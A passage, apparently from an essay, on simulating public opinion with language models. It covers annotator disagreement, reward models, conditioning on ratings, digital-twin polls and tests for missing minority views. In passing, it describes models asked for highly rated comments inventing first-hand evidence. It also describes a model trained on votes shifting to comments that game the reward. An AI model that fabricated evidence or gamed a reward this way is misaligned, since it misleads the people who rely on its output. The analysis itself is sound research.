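The list can also have gaps that the score doesn't show. A machine generated the references and people reviewed them, so the model gets no reward for including a view that both missed. If the list lacked the shopkeeper's point about deliveries before dawn, an answer that left it out could still get the full coverage reward.

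## Studies of ratings: predicting disagreement and asking for highly rated text

The town's forum stores members' votes alongside their comments. A model trained on both could predict how members would rate each simulated reply, and the official could ask for only highly rated replies, hoping to get the shopkeeper's argument without twenty copies of "Yes, charge them." This request also changes the mix of opinions, and how much it does so depends on how members' votes would have divided on each reply. So far, models predict that division fairly well for people whose earlier ratings were in the training data, and much less well for other people.

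Suppose members rate comments from 1 to 5. Everybody gives a 3 to a comment about the colour of the parking meters. A comment calling for a car ban gets a 1 from half the members and a 5 from the other half. Both comments average 3, so a model trained only on averages can't distinguish between them.

### Learning how particular people rate

Annotators, the people who label text for researchers, often disagree, and developers have usually kept only the majority's label or the average. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to predict the rating a particular annotator gave a particular text. They combined five datasets in which Americans had rated how intimate, offensive, polite or positive a text was, or how safe a chatbot conversation was. Together, the datasets held 147,297 ratings of 21,632 texts by 2,614 people. Some versions of the model,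 a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, received only the text. Others also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, an arbitrary number identifying the annotator, or both.

On new texts rated by annotators in the training data, the personal details improved the predictions a little and the identifying number improved them much more. Adding the details to the number made no further difference. For annotators who weren't in the training data, no version did noticeably better than the one that received only the text. An identifying number can't help predict a new annotator's ratings, but age or education would probably have helped at least a little if the model had learned how such groups rate.

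The researchers found that nearly all the gain from the demographic details came from annotators whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique, so the combination identified the individual. For annotators with a common profile, the details brought no consistent gain. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, that models predicted a user's written comments better from the user's earlier comments than from a description of the user.

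Orlikowski and colleagues also used Wasserstein distance to compare the predicted spread of ratings with the real one. On texts that divided annotators, the versions with identifying numbers came closest to the real spread. On four of the five tasks, they did almost as well on those texts as on texts that annotators agreed on. A version that receives only the text has the same input for every annotator, so if it outputs its most likely rating, it predicts no disagreement.

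This is encouraging for a forum that records who voted for what. In four of the five collections, each annotator had rated only about 40 to 50 texts, and regular voters on a forum would easily exceed that. But the method would represent the regular voters, so the official would still know little about members who never vote.

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, are more hopeful about demographic details. Their model, DeM-MoE, contains a pool of small networks called experts. For each rating, a gate uses the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographic groups to score the experts, then passes these inputs to the two or three with the highest scores. Training encourages different experts to specialise in different groups, which a single network might not do by itself.

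The paper compares DeM-MoE with five other models on five datasets. On the largest, in which 17,172 people rated the toxicity of 107,620 social media comments, DeM-MoE had the lowest error for every demographic group. It also did well on offensive comments and on ratings of how doctors speak to patients. On politeness, where annotators agreed most, it at best tied with other models. On the safety of chatbot conversations, the approach of Orlikowski and colleagues did better. Annotators disagreed about safety as much as they did in any other dataset, but their demographic groups hardly predicted their ratings, so the model's experts had little to specialise in.

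The toxicity result is some evidence that demographic details can help with annotators who weren't in the training data. Only about 40% of the annotators overlapped between training and testing, compared with 85% to 92% on the other datasets. But Xu and colleagues didn't report the errors on new annotators separately, so the gain may have come from the familiar ones.

Their measure of error, the average absolute difference between predicted and real ratings, also captures little about the spread of ratings. For the comment calling for a car ban, a model that predicted a 3 for everybody would be off by 2 points every time. A model that predicted 1 or 5 at random would be right half the time and off by 4 points the other half, which also averages 2. The two models would get the same score, although only the second reproduces the disagreement.

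### Asking for the spread directly

If the official has no voting records to train on, they could instead ask a model how much people would disagree. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, tested this on 144 short moral scenarios that 727 Americans had rated from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). They had four models rate each scenario 500 times, and also asked them what percentage of people would give each rating. Finally, they had the models estimate the mean and standard deviation (how far ratings typically lie from the mean) of people's ratings, and drew ratings from a bell curve with those values, cut off at the ends of the scale.

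These are the average total variation distances from the human ratings:

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 sampled ratings | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Stated percentages | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Stated mean and standard deviation | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Average of the two stated methods | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

Stating percentages halved GPT-5's error. The weaker models did better when they gave only a mean and a standard deviation, perhaps because nine percentages that add up to 100 are harder to produce. Qwen gave usable percentages for only 81 of the 144 scenarios.

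The comparison is somewhat unfair to sampling, because the prompt for the sampled ratings asked the model to rate the scenario without mentioning human participants. Nothing in that prompt called for different ratings across the 500 samples. In a second test, on 36 questions about family life from an international survey, the researchers told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant. For the pooled answers from 32 countries, GPT-4.1's sampled answers were still 0.52 away from the human ones, compared with 0.13 for its stated percentages. The survey results came out after the models' training data ended, but this was the fifth survey in its series, and the training data may have included material about earlier ones.

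A bell curve can misrepresent ratings on divisive questions. The ratings of the car-ban comment have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, but nobody gave it a 3. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation, cut off at 1 and 5 and rounded, puts 29% of ratings on 3 and about 10% at each end. Its total variation distance from the real ratings is 0.80. Dillion and colleagues also tried asking for a fuller description that could include two peaks, but on average it fitted worse than the plain bell curve, at 0.44 compared with 0.33.

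The models were also only moderately good at predicting which scenarios would divide people. The correlation between their estimated standard deviations and the real ones ranged from 0.32 for GPT-3.5 to 0.53 for GPT-5, so even GPT-5's estimates account for only about 28% of the variation in spread between scenarios. Part of the good fit may therefore come from matching the usual level of disagreement across scenarios, which is less useful to an official who wants to know whether this particular charge will divide the town.

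Some variation in ratings doesn't come from differences of opinion. People's ratings varied more on scenarios they found confusing, with a correlation of 0.38. If members can't tell whether the proposed charge applies on Sundays, they may rate a comment about it differently even if they hold the same views.

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help a model predict disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 set-ups on three tasks. Models trained to reason by rewards for answers that a program can check became worse at predicting disagreement. This training rewards a model for settling on one answer, which may explain the decline, though it is hard to be sure from this comparison. Asking an ordinary post-trained model to think step by step improved its predictions.

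### Whether reward models notice disagreement

The formula for preference training rests on the assumption that the gap between two reward scores matches the raters' split, so a 60/40 split should give a small gap. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) checked whether real reward models behave this way, using the individual judgments behind two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Even with pairs that had only ties and slight preferences set aside, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. The original public version of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with high disagreement.

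The reward models gave the two responses in a pair similarly different scores whether the annotators agreed or not. AUROC measures how well the models detected disagreement. Here it is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair without strong disagreement, and guessing would score 0.5. Reward models that give each response a single score reached between 0.40 and 0.49, and training them on every annotator's vote instead of the majority's made little difference. Models that predict a distribution of scores reached between 0.55 and 0.65, which is better than guessing but still means ranking the pairs wrongly at least a third of the time.

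The theory may therefore underestimate how much preference training suppresses minority responses. If a reward model treats a 60/40 split like a 90/10 split, training will suppress the minority response even more than the formula predicts from the raters' real votes.

Most of the disagreement, however, was about style. In a sample of divisive pairs that the researchers read, response length played a part in 38% of the cases from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Formatting, unclear requests and personal taste were also common factors. A reward model that detected all of this disagreement would capture differences in preference for long answers, but it might still miss a split in opinion on an issue such as parking.

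Language models that compare responses in place of human judges had the same problem. On MultiPref, such a model picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs that divided annotators and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on. The difference was larger on HelpSteer2, where it picked a winner in 57.3% of the divisive pairs and 64.6% of the others. A researcher who uses a model to decide which simulated comment is better would often get a confident answer when people disagree.

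Even a reward model designed to predict spread can't learn it reliably from comparisons alone, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out. Suppose people's scores for responses A and B follow bell curves with means μ and standard deviations σ. If the scores are independent, the share who prefer A is

Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means differ by 1 and the square root is 1, then 84% prefer A. If the means differ by 3 and the square root is 3, then 84% still prefer A, although people disagree far more about the quality of each response. The paper's remedy is to add some labels that record whether a response is better than each of two fixed thresholds. If 84% of people put a response above 2 and 16% put it above 4, the mean must be 3 and the standard deviation 1.

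A bell curve has one peak, so it would misrepresent the ratings of the car-ban comment even with the right mean and standard deviation. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that can predict several peaks. When tested on HelpSteer2's individual ratings, the model predicted multiple peaks more often for responses that annotators disagreed about more strongly.

### What a request for high ratings does to dissent

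A model trained on comments together with their scores learns a joint distribution, meaning a probability for every combination of text and score. By Bayes' rule, a request for high ratings then gives

P(text | high rating) = P(text) × P(high rating | text) / P(high rating)

The rule multiplies each text's usual probability by its chance of a high rating, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose a fifth of comments oppose the parking charge, and voters rate 10% of these highly, compared with 30% of the rest. Highly rated opposing comments make up 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of all comments, and other highly rated comments make up 0.8 × 0.3 = 24%. Opposition therefore falls from 20% of all comments to 2/26, or about 8%, of the highly rated ones.

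A perfect simulator would also produce 8% opposition, since that is the share among the forum's real highly rated comments. The official asked only for that group, and opposition is 24% among the comments without high ratings. If the official drew 26% of the replies from the highly rated group and 74% from the others, as on the real forum, opposition would return to 20%. Conditioning on high ratings also changes the mix of opinions much less than preference training, which at β = 0.1 raises the raters' odds to the tenth power.

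The effect on dissent also depends on whether a "high rating" means a high average or a high rating from one person. The car-ban comment will almost never average 4 or more, but a randomly chosen member has a 50% chance of giving it a 5. Nobody gives the comment about the colour of the meters a 5. Asking for replies with a high average would therefore remove the call for a ban, while asking for replies that one random member would give a 5 would favour it. If the model had learned how individual members vote, the official could also ask for replies that opponents of the charge would rate highly. That would be a good way to find the opposition's best arguments, though it wouldn't show how many opponents there are.

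### Placing the rating before or after the text

The order of text and rating in the training data determines how the official can use the ratings. If each score comes before its comment, the official writes a high score in the prompt and the model continues with a comment that fits it. If each score comes after its comment, the model writes a comment, then predicts how members would rate it. The official can keep all the comments with their predicted scores, or discard those with low scores.

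*Virtual Comments*, Gwern's proposal for simulated criticism of forum posts, puts a high score in the prompt by default. But it warns that writing a good comment without searching or filtering may be too hard for a model. Gwern therefore suggests putting the score after the comment and discarding comments with low predicted scores, since an author's attention is more valuable than computing time.

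With a perfect model, these would be the results for the example above:

| Method | Share of replies opposing the charge | Drafts needed for 100 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Predict scores afterwards and keep everything | 20% | 100 |
| Put a high score before the text | 8% | 100 |
| Draw a score afterwards and discard replies without a high one | 8% | 385 |
| Discard replies with less than a 20% chance of a high score | 0% | 125 |

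Putting a high score before the comment gives the same mix as discarding low-scoring comments afterwards, if the program draws each score at random from the model's predictions. A fixed cut-off is much harsher. In the example, every opposing comment has a 10% chance of a high rating, so a cut-off at 20% removes all of them, even though some would have been among the forum's best-rated comments. Someone who wants only the five most useful criticisms of a draft might accept that. The official should keep every comment and use the predicted scores only to decide what to read first.

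Real models make different errors in each case. When a model starts from a high score, the score may stop influencing the text halfway through, and the result is an ordinary comment. A model that predicts the score afterwards can use the finished comment, but if it underestimates how often members reward unpopular arguments, too many of those arguments will be discarded.

### Invented evidence

Asking a model for highly rated text can also produce false claims. In *Virtual Comments*, Gwern describes outputs that Oliver Habryka had shown him from a base model prompted for comments with high karma or high agreement. Highly rated comments on LessWrong often contain strong evidence, such as a citation or an account of the writer's own experience, and the model made up evidence of this kind. Gwern gives a hypothetical example in which a simulated Gwern claims to have tried something over a hundred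 times without success. His observation is informal, with no count of how often the model made up evidence and no comparison with other prompts.

Invented first-hand evidence is probably common in replies from a simulator asked for highly rated comments. Suppose 5% of the forum's comments report first-hand evidence, and voters rate 80% of these highly, compared with 20% of the others. First-hand evidence then appears in 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%, of highly rated comments. A perfect simulator asked for high ratings would include it in the same share of its replies, even though nobody had kept the delivery logs or counted the empty parking spaces they described. The official could therefore be badly misled by reading the replies as testimony, even if the simulator imitated the forum accurately.

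Predicting the score after the text doesn't solve this, because the model can't check whether the shopkeeper exists. It predicts a high score for a comment with an invented delivery log, so the comment passes the filter.

Gwern considers several alternatives, such as choosing the scores at random or generating comments at every combination of karma and agreement and showing them in a grid. The grid would help the official, because comments with high karma and low agreement are those that members found worth reading but disagreed with. It would not prevent invented evidence, which presumably earns karma whichever side it supports.

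### When expectations about rated text carry over

People know from experience what a high rating usually means, and under some conditions this knowledge would also apply to generated text. Suppose a reader has enjoyed seven in ten of the books she bought with an average rating of 4.8 stars. If she asks a simulator for 4.8-star books, she should expect to enjoy about seven in ten of those too, provided that the simulator has learned the real distribution of books and ratings and that her books are a fair sample of those it learned from. Her experience of how ratings go with enjoyment is enough for this, even if she couldn't write a book or predict a sentence of one.

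The same reasoning can still apply after further training if whether a comment qualifies depends only on its text. Suppose developers reward a model equally for all comments of at least 100 words, give an unlimited penalty to shorter ones, and keep the usual KL penalty. The formula for preference training implies that the short comments disappear and the long ones keep their relative proportions, which gives exactly the original distribution conditioned on length. If 15% of the forum's long comments oppose the charge, 15% of the trained model's comments will too.

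Ratings are different because they also depend on things outside the text, such as the time of posting or the mood of the voters. Suppose 99% of a forum's comments argue about the charge, and each has a 10% chance of a high score, depending on who is online. The other 1% thank the volunteers who run the forum and always get a high score. Among the highly rated comments, 91% argue about the charge and 9% thank the volunteers.

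A model trained on comments together with their scores would reproduce that mix when asked for high scores. But only about 18% of its replies would get a high score if posted, because the arguments would again need luck to score highly. Asking for a high rating therefore produces text that resembles highly rated text but won't necessarily be rated highly.

Developers might try to fix this by training the model on the votes its comments actually receive. If the reward were 1 for a high score and 0 otherwise, with β = 0.1, about 99% of the trained model's comments would thank the volunteers. If the penalty for failing to score highly were unlimited, all of them would. The official, who knows that highly rated comments on the forum are nearly always about the issue, would be completely wrong to assume the same of the trained model's comments.

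Enjoyment and truth also depend on more than the text. A reader might enjoy a memoir partly because the events in it happened, and the forum's voters trusted the shopkeeper's log because he had really kept one. Someone who has read many highly rated comments can reasonably predict the length and tone of generated ones and which side they take, because those are properties of the text, but can't tell from that experience whether the evidence in them is real.

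Even for properties of the text, expectations carry over only as far as the simulator has learned the real distribution. Two forecasters who learn correctly from the same data, and who start by treating the same outcomes as possible, will eventually agree in their predictions, but the theorem that proves this doesn't establish how much data they need. They may agree about some properties long before they agree about others. The official might find that the simulated comments have the right length and tone and still be wrong to expect the right share of opponents.

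## Tests on the samples: which failures show and which stay hidden

The official can find some errors by reading the simulated replies. If all hundred support the charge, something is probably wrong, and if a reply cites a council report, the official can check whether the report exists. Other errors don't show in any single reply, or even in the totals for any single question. Most of the visible signs don't prove an error either, because real people sometimes agree with each other, split evenly, refuse to take sides or make things up.

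| Failure | Sign in the sample | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | Nearly all replies take one position or give one reason | Members really agree, or the prompt asked for the best or likeliest reply |
| Drift towards uniform answers | Answers split almost evenly on every question | Members are evenly divided on these questions |
| Exaggerated groups | Nearly all simulated villagers disagree with nearly all simulated townspeople | The charge affects the two groups very differently |
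| A missing minority view | A view that some members hold never appears | The sample is too small, or the human answers behind the view were careless or fake |
| A minority view in the majority's wording | Opponents concede the supporters' main points and write in the same tone | The forum has a shared style, or moderators delete blunt comments |
| Hedging or refusal | Replies list both sides or decline to take one | Many members are undecided |
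| Invented evidence | Replies cite logs, counts or reports that nobody can trace | Members also misremember and exaggerate |

The official needs some human answers to rule out most of these explanations. A simulator that has narrowed produces the same sample as an accurate simulator of a forum whose members agree, and exaggerated differences between groups look like real polarisation. Drift towards an even split is easier to test. If the official changes the order of the options and the answers follow the positions instead of the content, the even split is not evidence of what the members think.

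### The signs in a large simulated poll

In 2026, Pew Research Center compared people's survey answers with simulated ones. The researchers created a "digital twin" for each of 6,700 people who had taken a survey in January. Each twin was a simulated respondent with that person's characteristics, run on Claude Opus 4.6 (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026). They did the same for two later surveys, with 3,398 and 4,981 people. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, concludes that the twins estimated the public mood poorly, especially among Republicans and Black adults.

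Some of the results would have looked suspicious even without the human answers. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98% of the twins thought that China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42% of real adults. All of them thought China had been getting stronger, compared with 62% of real adults.

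Other errors were harder to spot. One question asked how well the phrase "stands up for what he believes in" describes President Trump:

| | Very well | Fairly well | Not too well | Not at all well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. adults | 38% | 27% | 14% | 21% |
| Digital twins | 39% | 61% | 0% | 0% |

The share of twins who answered "very well" differs from the adults' share by one percentage point, and a majority of both groups thought the phrase fitted. But 35% of adults thought it didn't fit, and none of the twins did. The total variation distance between the two groups' answers is 0.35.

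The twins expressed less uncertainty than real people. On opinion questions that offered "not sure", people chose it 16% of the time and the twins 4%, according to Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026). The instructions had told the twins that it was realistic not to know some things. The twins were also too well informed. When asked which of several things the First Amendment guarantees, 98% of them picked freedom of the press, compared with 52% of real adults. An official who reads confident, accurate replies may therefore be reading answers that misrepresent the public.

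### How many replies it takes to notice an absence

If 1% of members call for a car ban and the simulator does so at the same rate, the chance that n independent replies contain no such call is 0.99ⁿ. To bring that chance down to 5%, the official needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

or 299 replies.

| Share of members with the view | Replies needed for a 95% chance of at least one | Chance that 1,000 replies contain none |
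|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | practically zero |
| 1% | 299 | 0.004% |
| 0.5% | 598 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 37% |

Finding no call for a ban in 1,000 replies would be strong evidence that the simulator produces the view too rarely, since a faithful simulator would produce none in about one in 23,000 such samples. Finding two would also be suspicious, because a faithful simulator would produce two or fewer only about 0.3% of the time. But finding none in 100 replies is compatible with any rate up to about 3%.

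The calculation assumes that the official draws each reply in a separate run. If the model writes all 299 replies as a single list, the earlier replies can influence the later ones, so they are not independent. The official should also decide in advance which view to look for. An official who checks 20 views, each held by 1% of members, should expect one of them to be missing from the 299 replies by chance.

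The human figure can also be wrong. If 5 of 500 polled members want a ban, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%. Some of those five may not mean it. If 4% of respondents clicked at random on a question with four options, they alone would give each option about 1%. A simulator that never chose the rarest option might then be closer than the poll to what people think. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports that removing bogus respondents generally improves the data, but that no single method reliably solves the problem.

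### Passing as human, one reply at a time

Researchers often test simulators by asking whether anyone can tell their output from human responses. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers validate simulated participants, lists several studies that treat a judge's failure to tell the difference as evidence of validity.

If 1% of human replies call for a car ban and a simulator's only fault is that its replies never do, the total variation distance between the two sources is 0.01. The best possible accuracy for a classifier given single replies, half of them human, is one half plus half that distance. Even a perfect classifier of this kind, like the distinguisher in adversarial training, is therefore right only 50.5% of the time. A researcher who looked only at overall accuracy would need about 40,000 judgments before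 50.5% stood two standard errors above guessing. Counting calls for a ban in a few hundred replies would reveal the same fault. If the classifier were given 299 replies at once, all from one source, it would be right about 97.5% of the time.

Human judges are likely to notice even less than this classifier, because they don't know how common each view is. They judge each reply by whether a member could have written it, and a hundred politely worded replies in favour of the charge could all pass. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence that a model reflects the range of members' views.

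### Answers that match separately but not together

Counting the answers to each question separately can also miss a large error. If the same half of the members supports both the parking charge and the village buses, a simulator that answers the two questions independently can get both totals right but miss that the supporters are the same people.

| | Members | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Support both | 50% | 25% |
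| Support only the charge | 0% | 25% |
| Support only the buses | 0% | 25% |
| Oppose both | 50% | 25% |

The total variation distance is zero on each question alone, but on the two together it is ½ × (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. Half the simulated members hold a combination of views that no real member holds. If the council put both measures into one package, the simulator would predict that 25% of members want all of it, when the true figure is 50%. With ten such questions, the joint distance rises to 0.998, even though the simulated answers to each question still match the real ones exactly in their proportions.

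An official who draws a fresh hundred replies for each question creates this fault through the test itself, because no simulated member answers more than one question. To check whether the model also has the fault, the official can state in the prompt that a member supports the charge, then ask about the buses. Real supporters would all say yes, but this simulator would say yes only half the time.

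*Synthetic replacements for human survey data* found that ChatGPT's average ratings were close to those in the human survey, but the regression coefficients, which describe how ratings vary with people's characteristics, often differed significantly.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolating to Unknown Opinions Using LLMs*, tested correlations between opinions directly. They gave Llama-2 7B chat, a small post-trained model, a person's view on one of five subjects (climate change, gun control, birth control, same-sex marriage or religion) and asked for that person's views on 20 other topics. They compared the model's answer probabilities with the answers of real people who held the stated view, again scoring the match as 1 minus the scaled Wasserstein distance.

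| | Average over the ten stated views | Range |
|---|---|---|
| No view stated | 0.36 | 0.28–0.45 |
| View stated in the prompt | 0.41 | 0.35–0.51 |
| Model trained towards the stated view | 0.53 | 0.44–0.62 |

Stating a view in the prompt helped in nine cases out of ten. The exception was a negative view on climate change, where the score fell from 0.40 to 0.38, although the paper's text says prompting helped in all circumstances. In training, the model wrote several responses on the stated subject, a reward model ranked them by the side they took, and the researchers trained the model on the highest-ranked ones. Its answers on other topics also moved closer to those of real people, which suggests the model had learned some of the links between opinions.

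The scores are still very low. By the paper's formula, an even split across the answer options would score at least 0.5 on any question, because even if everyone chose the answer at one end of the scale, it would be only half the maximum distance away. Prompting scored above 0.5 in one case out of ten, and four of the trained models' ten scores were below 0.5. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from less lopsided answers. A useful control would be to state the opposite view in the prompt and check that the match gets worse.

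A simulator can also link opinions too tightly. Hullman and colleagues cite work showing that models are less consistent when they play someone whose views don't fit the stereotype, such as a conservative who is open to immigration. They also cite evidence that perhaps only a minority of people hold coherent political views. If so, a simulator that gave every member coherent views would leave out much of the forum, including supporters of the charge who oppose the buses because of the route.

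### Checks that need few human answers

Collecting human answers to every question would defeat the purpose of simulating them. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes two kinds of test that need few or no human answers. In its case study, models rated how harmful various claims would be to particular groups on a six-point scale, answering as a man, as a woman and as an average person.

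One kind of test checks whether the answers are logically consistent. The weak version requires a population's average to lie between the averages of the groups that make it up. If simulated men average 2 and simulated women 4, an average person can't be at 5. The strong version requires a single mix of groups to explain the overall average on every claim in a topic. If villagers average 3 and townspeople 5, an overall average of 4 implies that half the population lives in town. If the next question gives 2 for villagers, 4 for townspeople and 3.8 overall, it implies that 90% do. Both results pass the weak version, but together they fail the strong one because the same population can't have both mixes.

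Neumann and colleagues ran these tests on six models, four divisive topics and four ways of asking for the average view, a total of 96 combinations. Only 12 had an average that plausibly fell between the two groups on at least 80% of claims, and only 2 reached 90%. A fixed mix of men and women could plausibly explain the results in 19 combinations.

More combinations passed the strong test than the weak one at 80%, which shouldn't be possible, since a fixed mix always puts the average between the groups. Random variation in the samples probably explains it. If a model's men, women and average person held exactly the same view, each of the three measured averages would be equally likely to fall in the middle, so the average person's would do so only about a third of the time. The strong test allows for this variation but the weak one largely doesn't, so some failures on the weak test may mean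 only that the model showed hardly any difference between men and women.

Failing the averaging test shows that something is wrong with a simulation, but a simulator can also pass automatically, even if none of its answers are right. Pew's researchers calculated their overall figures from the same digital twins as their group figures, so the two had to agree. The twins still missed real opinion by as much as 56 percentage points on the question about trade with China.

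The other kind of test checks whether differences between groups are plausible to the people concerned. Men and women should agree on how harmful it is to claim that a circle is round, and should differ on claims about abortion. None of the nine models tested met both expectations. One version of GPT-3.5 put men and women 0.72 points apart on the obvious claims, while GPT-4 produced almost no difference on either topic. GPT-4.1 came close, with a gap of 0.12 points on the obvious claims and 0.43 on abortion. It failed because the first gap was statistically significant, although too small to matter for most purposes.

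The researchers also compared the gaps with about 1,600 human ratings. The GPT-3.5 models tended to exaggerate differences on topics that hardly divided people, while the newer models tended to shrink them on topics that did. On abortion, GPT-5-mini's gap was about 1.9 points smaller than the human one. Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that Pew's twins, unlike the newer models, tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. The official therefore can't know in advance whether a synthetic sample will exaggerate differences or shrink them.

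Neumann and colleagues used their own fact-checking expertise to decide which differences were plausible. That is reasonable for claims about circles, but riskier for a question on which outsiders hold stereotypes. If the official believes that villagers resent the town, a simulator that exaggerates their resentment will pass, so asking a few villagers would be a better check.

Improving one result can make another worse. When the researchers trained a GPT-3.5 model on human ratings of 40 claims, its group differences met every expectation, but it passed the averaging test less often than before. The 2025 version of *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* also tested whether answers stay the same when a developer updates a model, and found significant changes among three versions of GPT-3.5.

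Stable answers can still be inaccurate. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a research blog post, describes a study by Jahn and colleagues that repeated a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves and compared 21 simulated datasets with three human samples. The simulated samples became good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not as good at reproducing human answers.

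### When simulated answers can replace human ones

Hullman and colleagues draw on work in econometrics for two conditions that must hold before a researcher can simply use simulated answers in place of human ones.

The model must not have trained on the test questions or on other questions of the kind the researcher wants to study. Otherwise, good results may reflect memorized answers, as they can with published polls. Researchers can check this only if the developer documents the training data or the questions are newer than the data. For the largest commercial models, which tend to imitate people best, developers usually disclose only the training data's cut-off date.

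Replacing human answers with simulated ones must also leave the quantity the researcher wants to estimate unchanged. A small average error doesn't guarantee this. If a simulator overstates support by 5 points among townspeople and understates it by 5 points among an equal number of villagers, the total is right but the difference between the groups is off by 10 points. In one demonstration that Hullman and colleagues cite, labels that were 90% accurate produced an estimate with a bias of about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. They point out that a researcher who could be sure the quantity would stay unchanged would no longer need the simulation.

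Their alternative is statistical calibration, which uses a sample of human answers to correct the simulated ones. Say the simulator predicts the answers of 10,000 members and finds 80% support for the charge. The official also polls 200 of them at random. The simulator predicted 79% support among those 200, but only 55% of them actually support it, so the corrected estimate is

80% − (79% − 55%) = 56%

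This works even if the simulator is badly biased, provided that the polled members are a fair sample. But the simulator adds little to the poll. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave no more precision than 11,275 human decisions would have. Calibration also does little for rare views. If 1% of the forum holds a view, there is a 13% chance that none of the 200 polled members holds it, and correcting a percentage doesn't supply missing arguments.

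Pollsters have a strong reason to want more from simulation, because only about 0.5% to 2% of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts, according to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter describe Gallup's trials with Simile, an AI company founded by Stanford researchers. Starting in autumn 2025, about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel gave in-depth interviews. Gallup used these and ordinary survey answers to build an AI agent for each person.

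Gallup reports that the agents' answers, taken together, were close enough to human ones to justify more research, particularly on questions close to the interview topics. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge how close they were, and the finding covers the general population, not particular groups. Gallup still plans to test how quickly accuracy falls as questions move away from the interview topics, how well the agents reproduce differences between groups, and how soon they go out of date. It says it won't use simulated answers for its published population estimates.

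### From measured questions to new ones

A simulator that does well on some questions may not do well on others. In Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026), approval of President Trump among the simulated twins was 46% in both January and April 2026. Real approval was 37% and then 34%. The same 46% would have looked accurate in February 2025, when Pew's real result was 47%. Nearly all of the error came from Republicans. In April, 88% of their twins approved, compared with 69% of the real people. The twins for Democrats were within 3 points both times, so a check on Democrats alone would have missed the problem.

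Success with one model may not carry over to another either. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists the questions on which GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 came within 5 points of the human answers, and each model did so on some questions where the other didn't. Accuracy also varies by subject. Hullman and colleagues cite a large study in which models reproduced 77% of the main effects found in human experiments overall, but only 42% in experiments on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. They also warn that people tend to assume a model's abilities extend from one task to another as a person's would. Someone who understands why villagers oppose a parking charge could probably guess what they think of a bus fare, but a model might not be able to if it learned the first opinion from articles about parking.

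Very few researchers have tested simulators on questions that are new to the model. According to a review that Hullman and colleagues cite, only one of 53 studies compared a model's predictions for new scenarios with human predictions of the same results.

Researchers can safely generalise from a random sample of questions to the full list if they define that list in advance. The official could write down 200 local questions, choose 20 at random, poll the members on those and compare the answers with the simulator's. If the simulator came within 5 points of the poll on 18 of the 20, it would probably do so on between two-thirds and nearly all of the 200. The official still wouldn't know which of the remaining questions it gets wrong, and the result wouldn't apply to a question about parking unless the list had included such questions.
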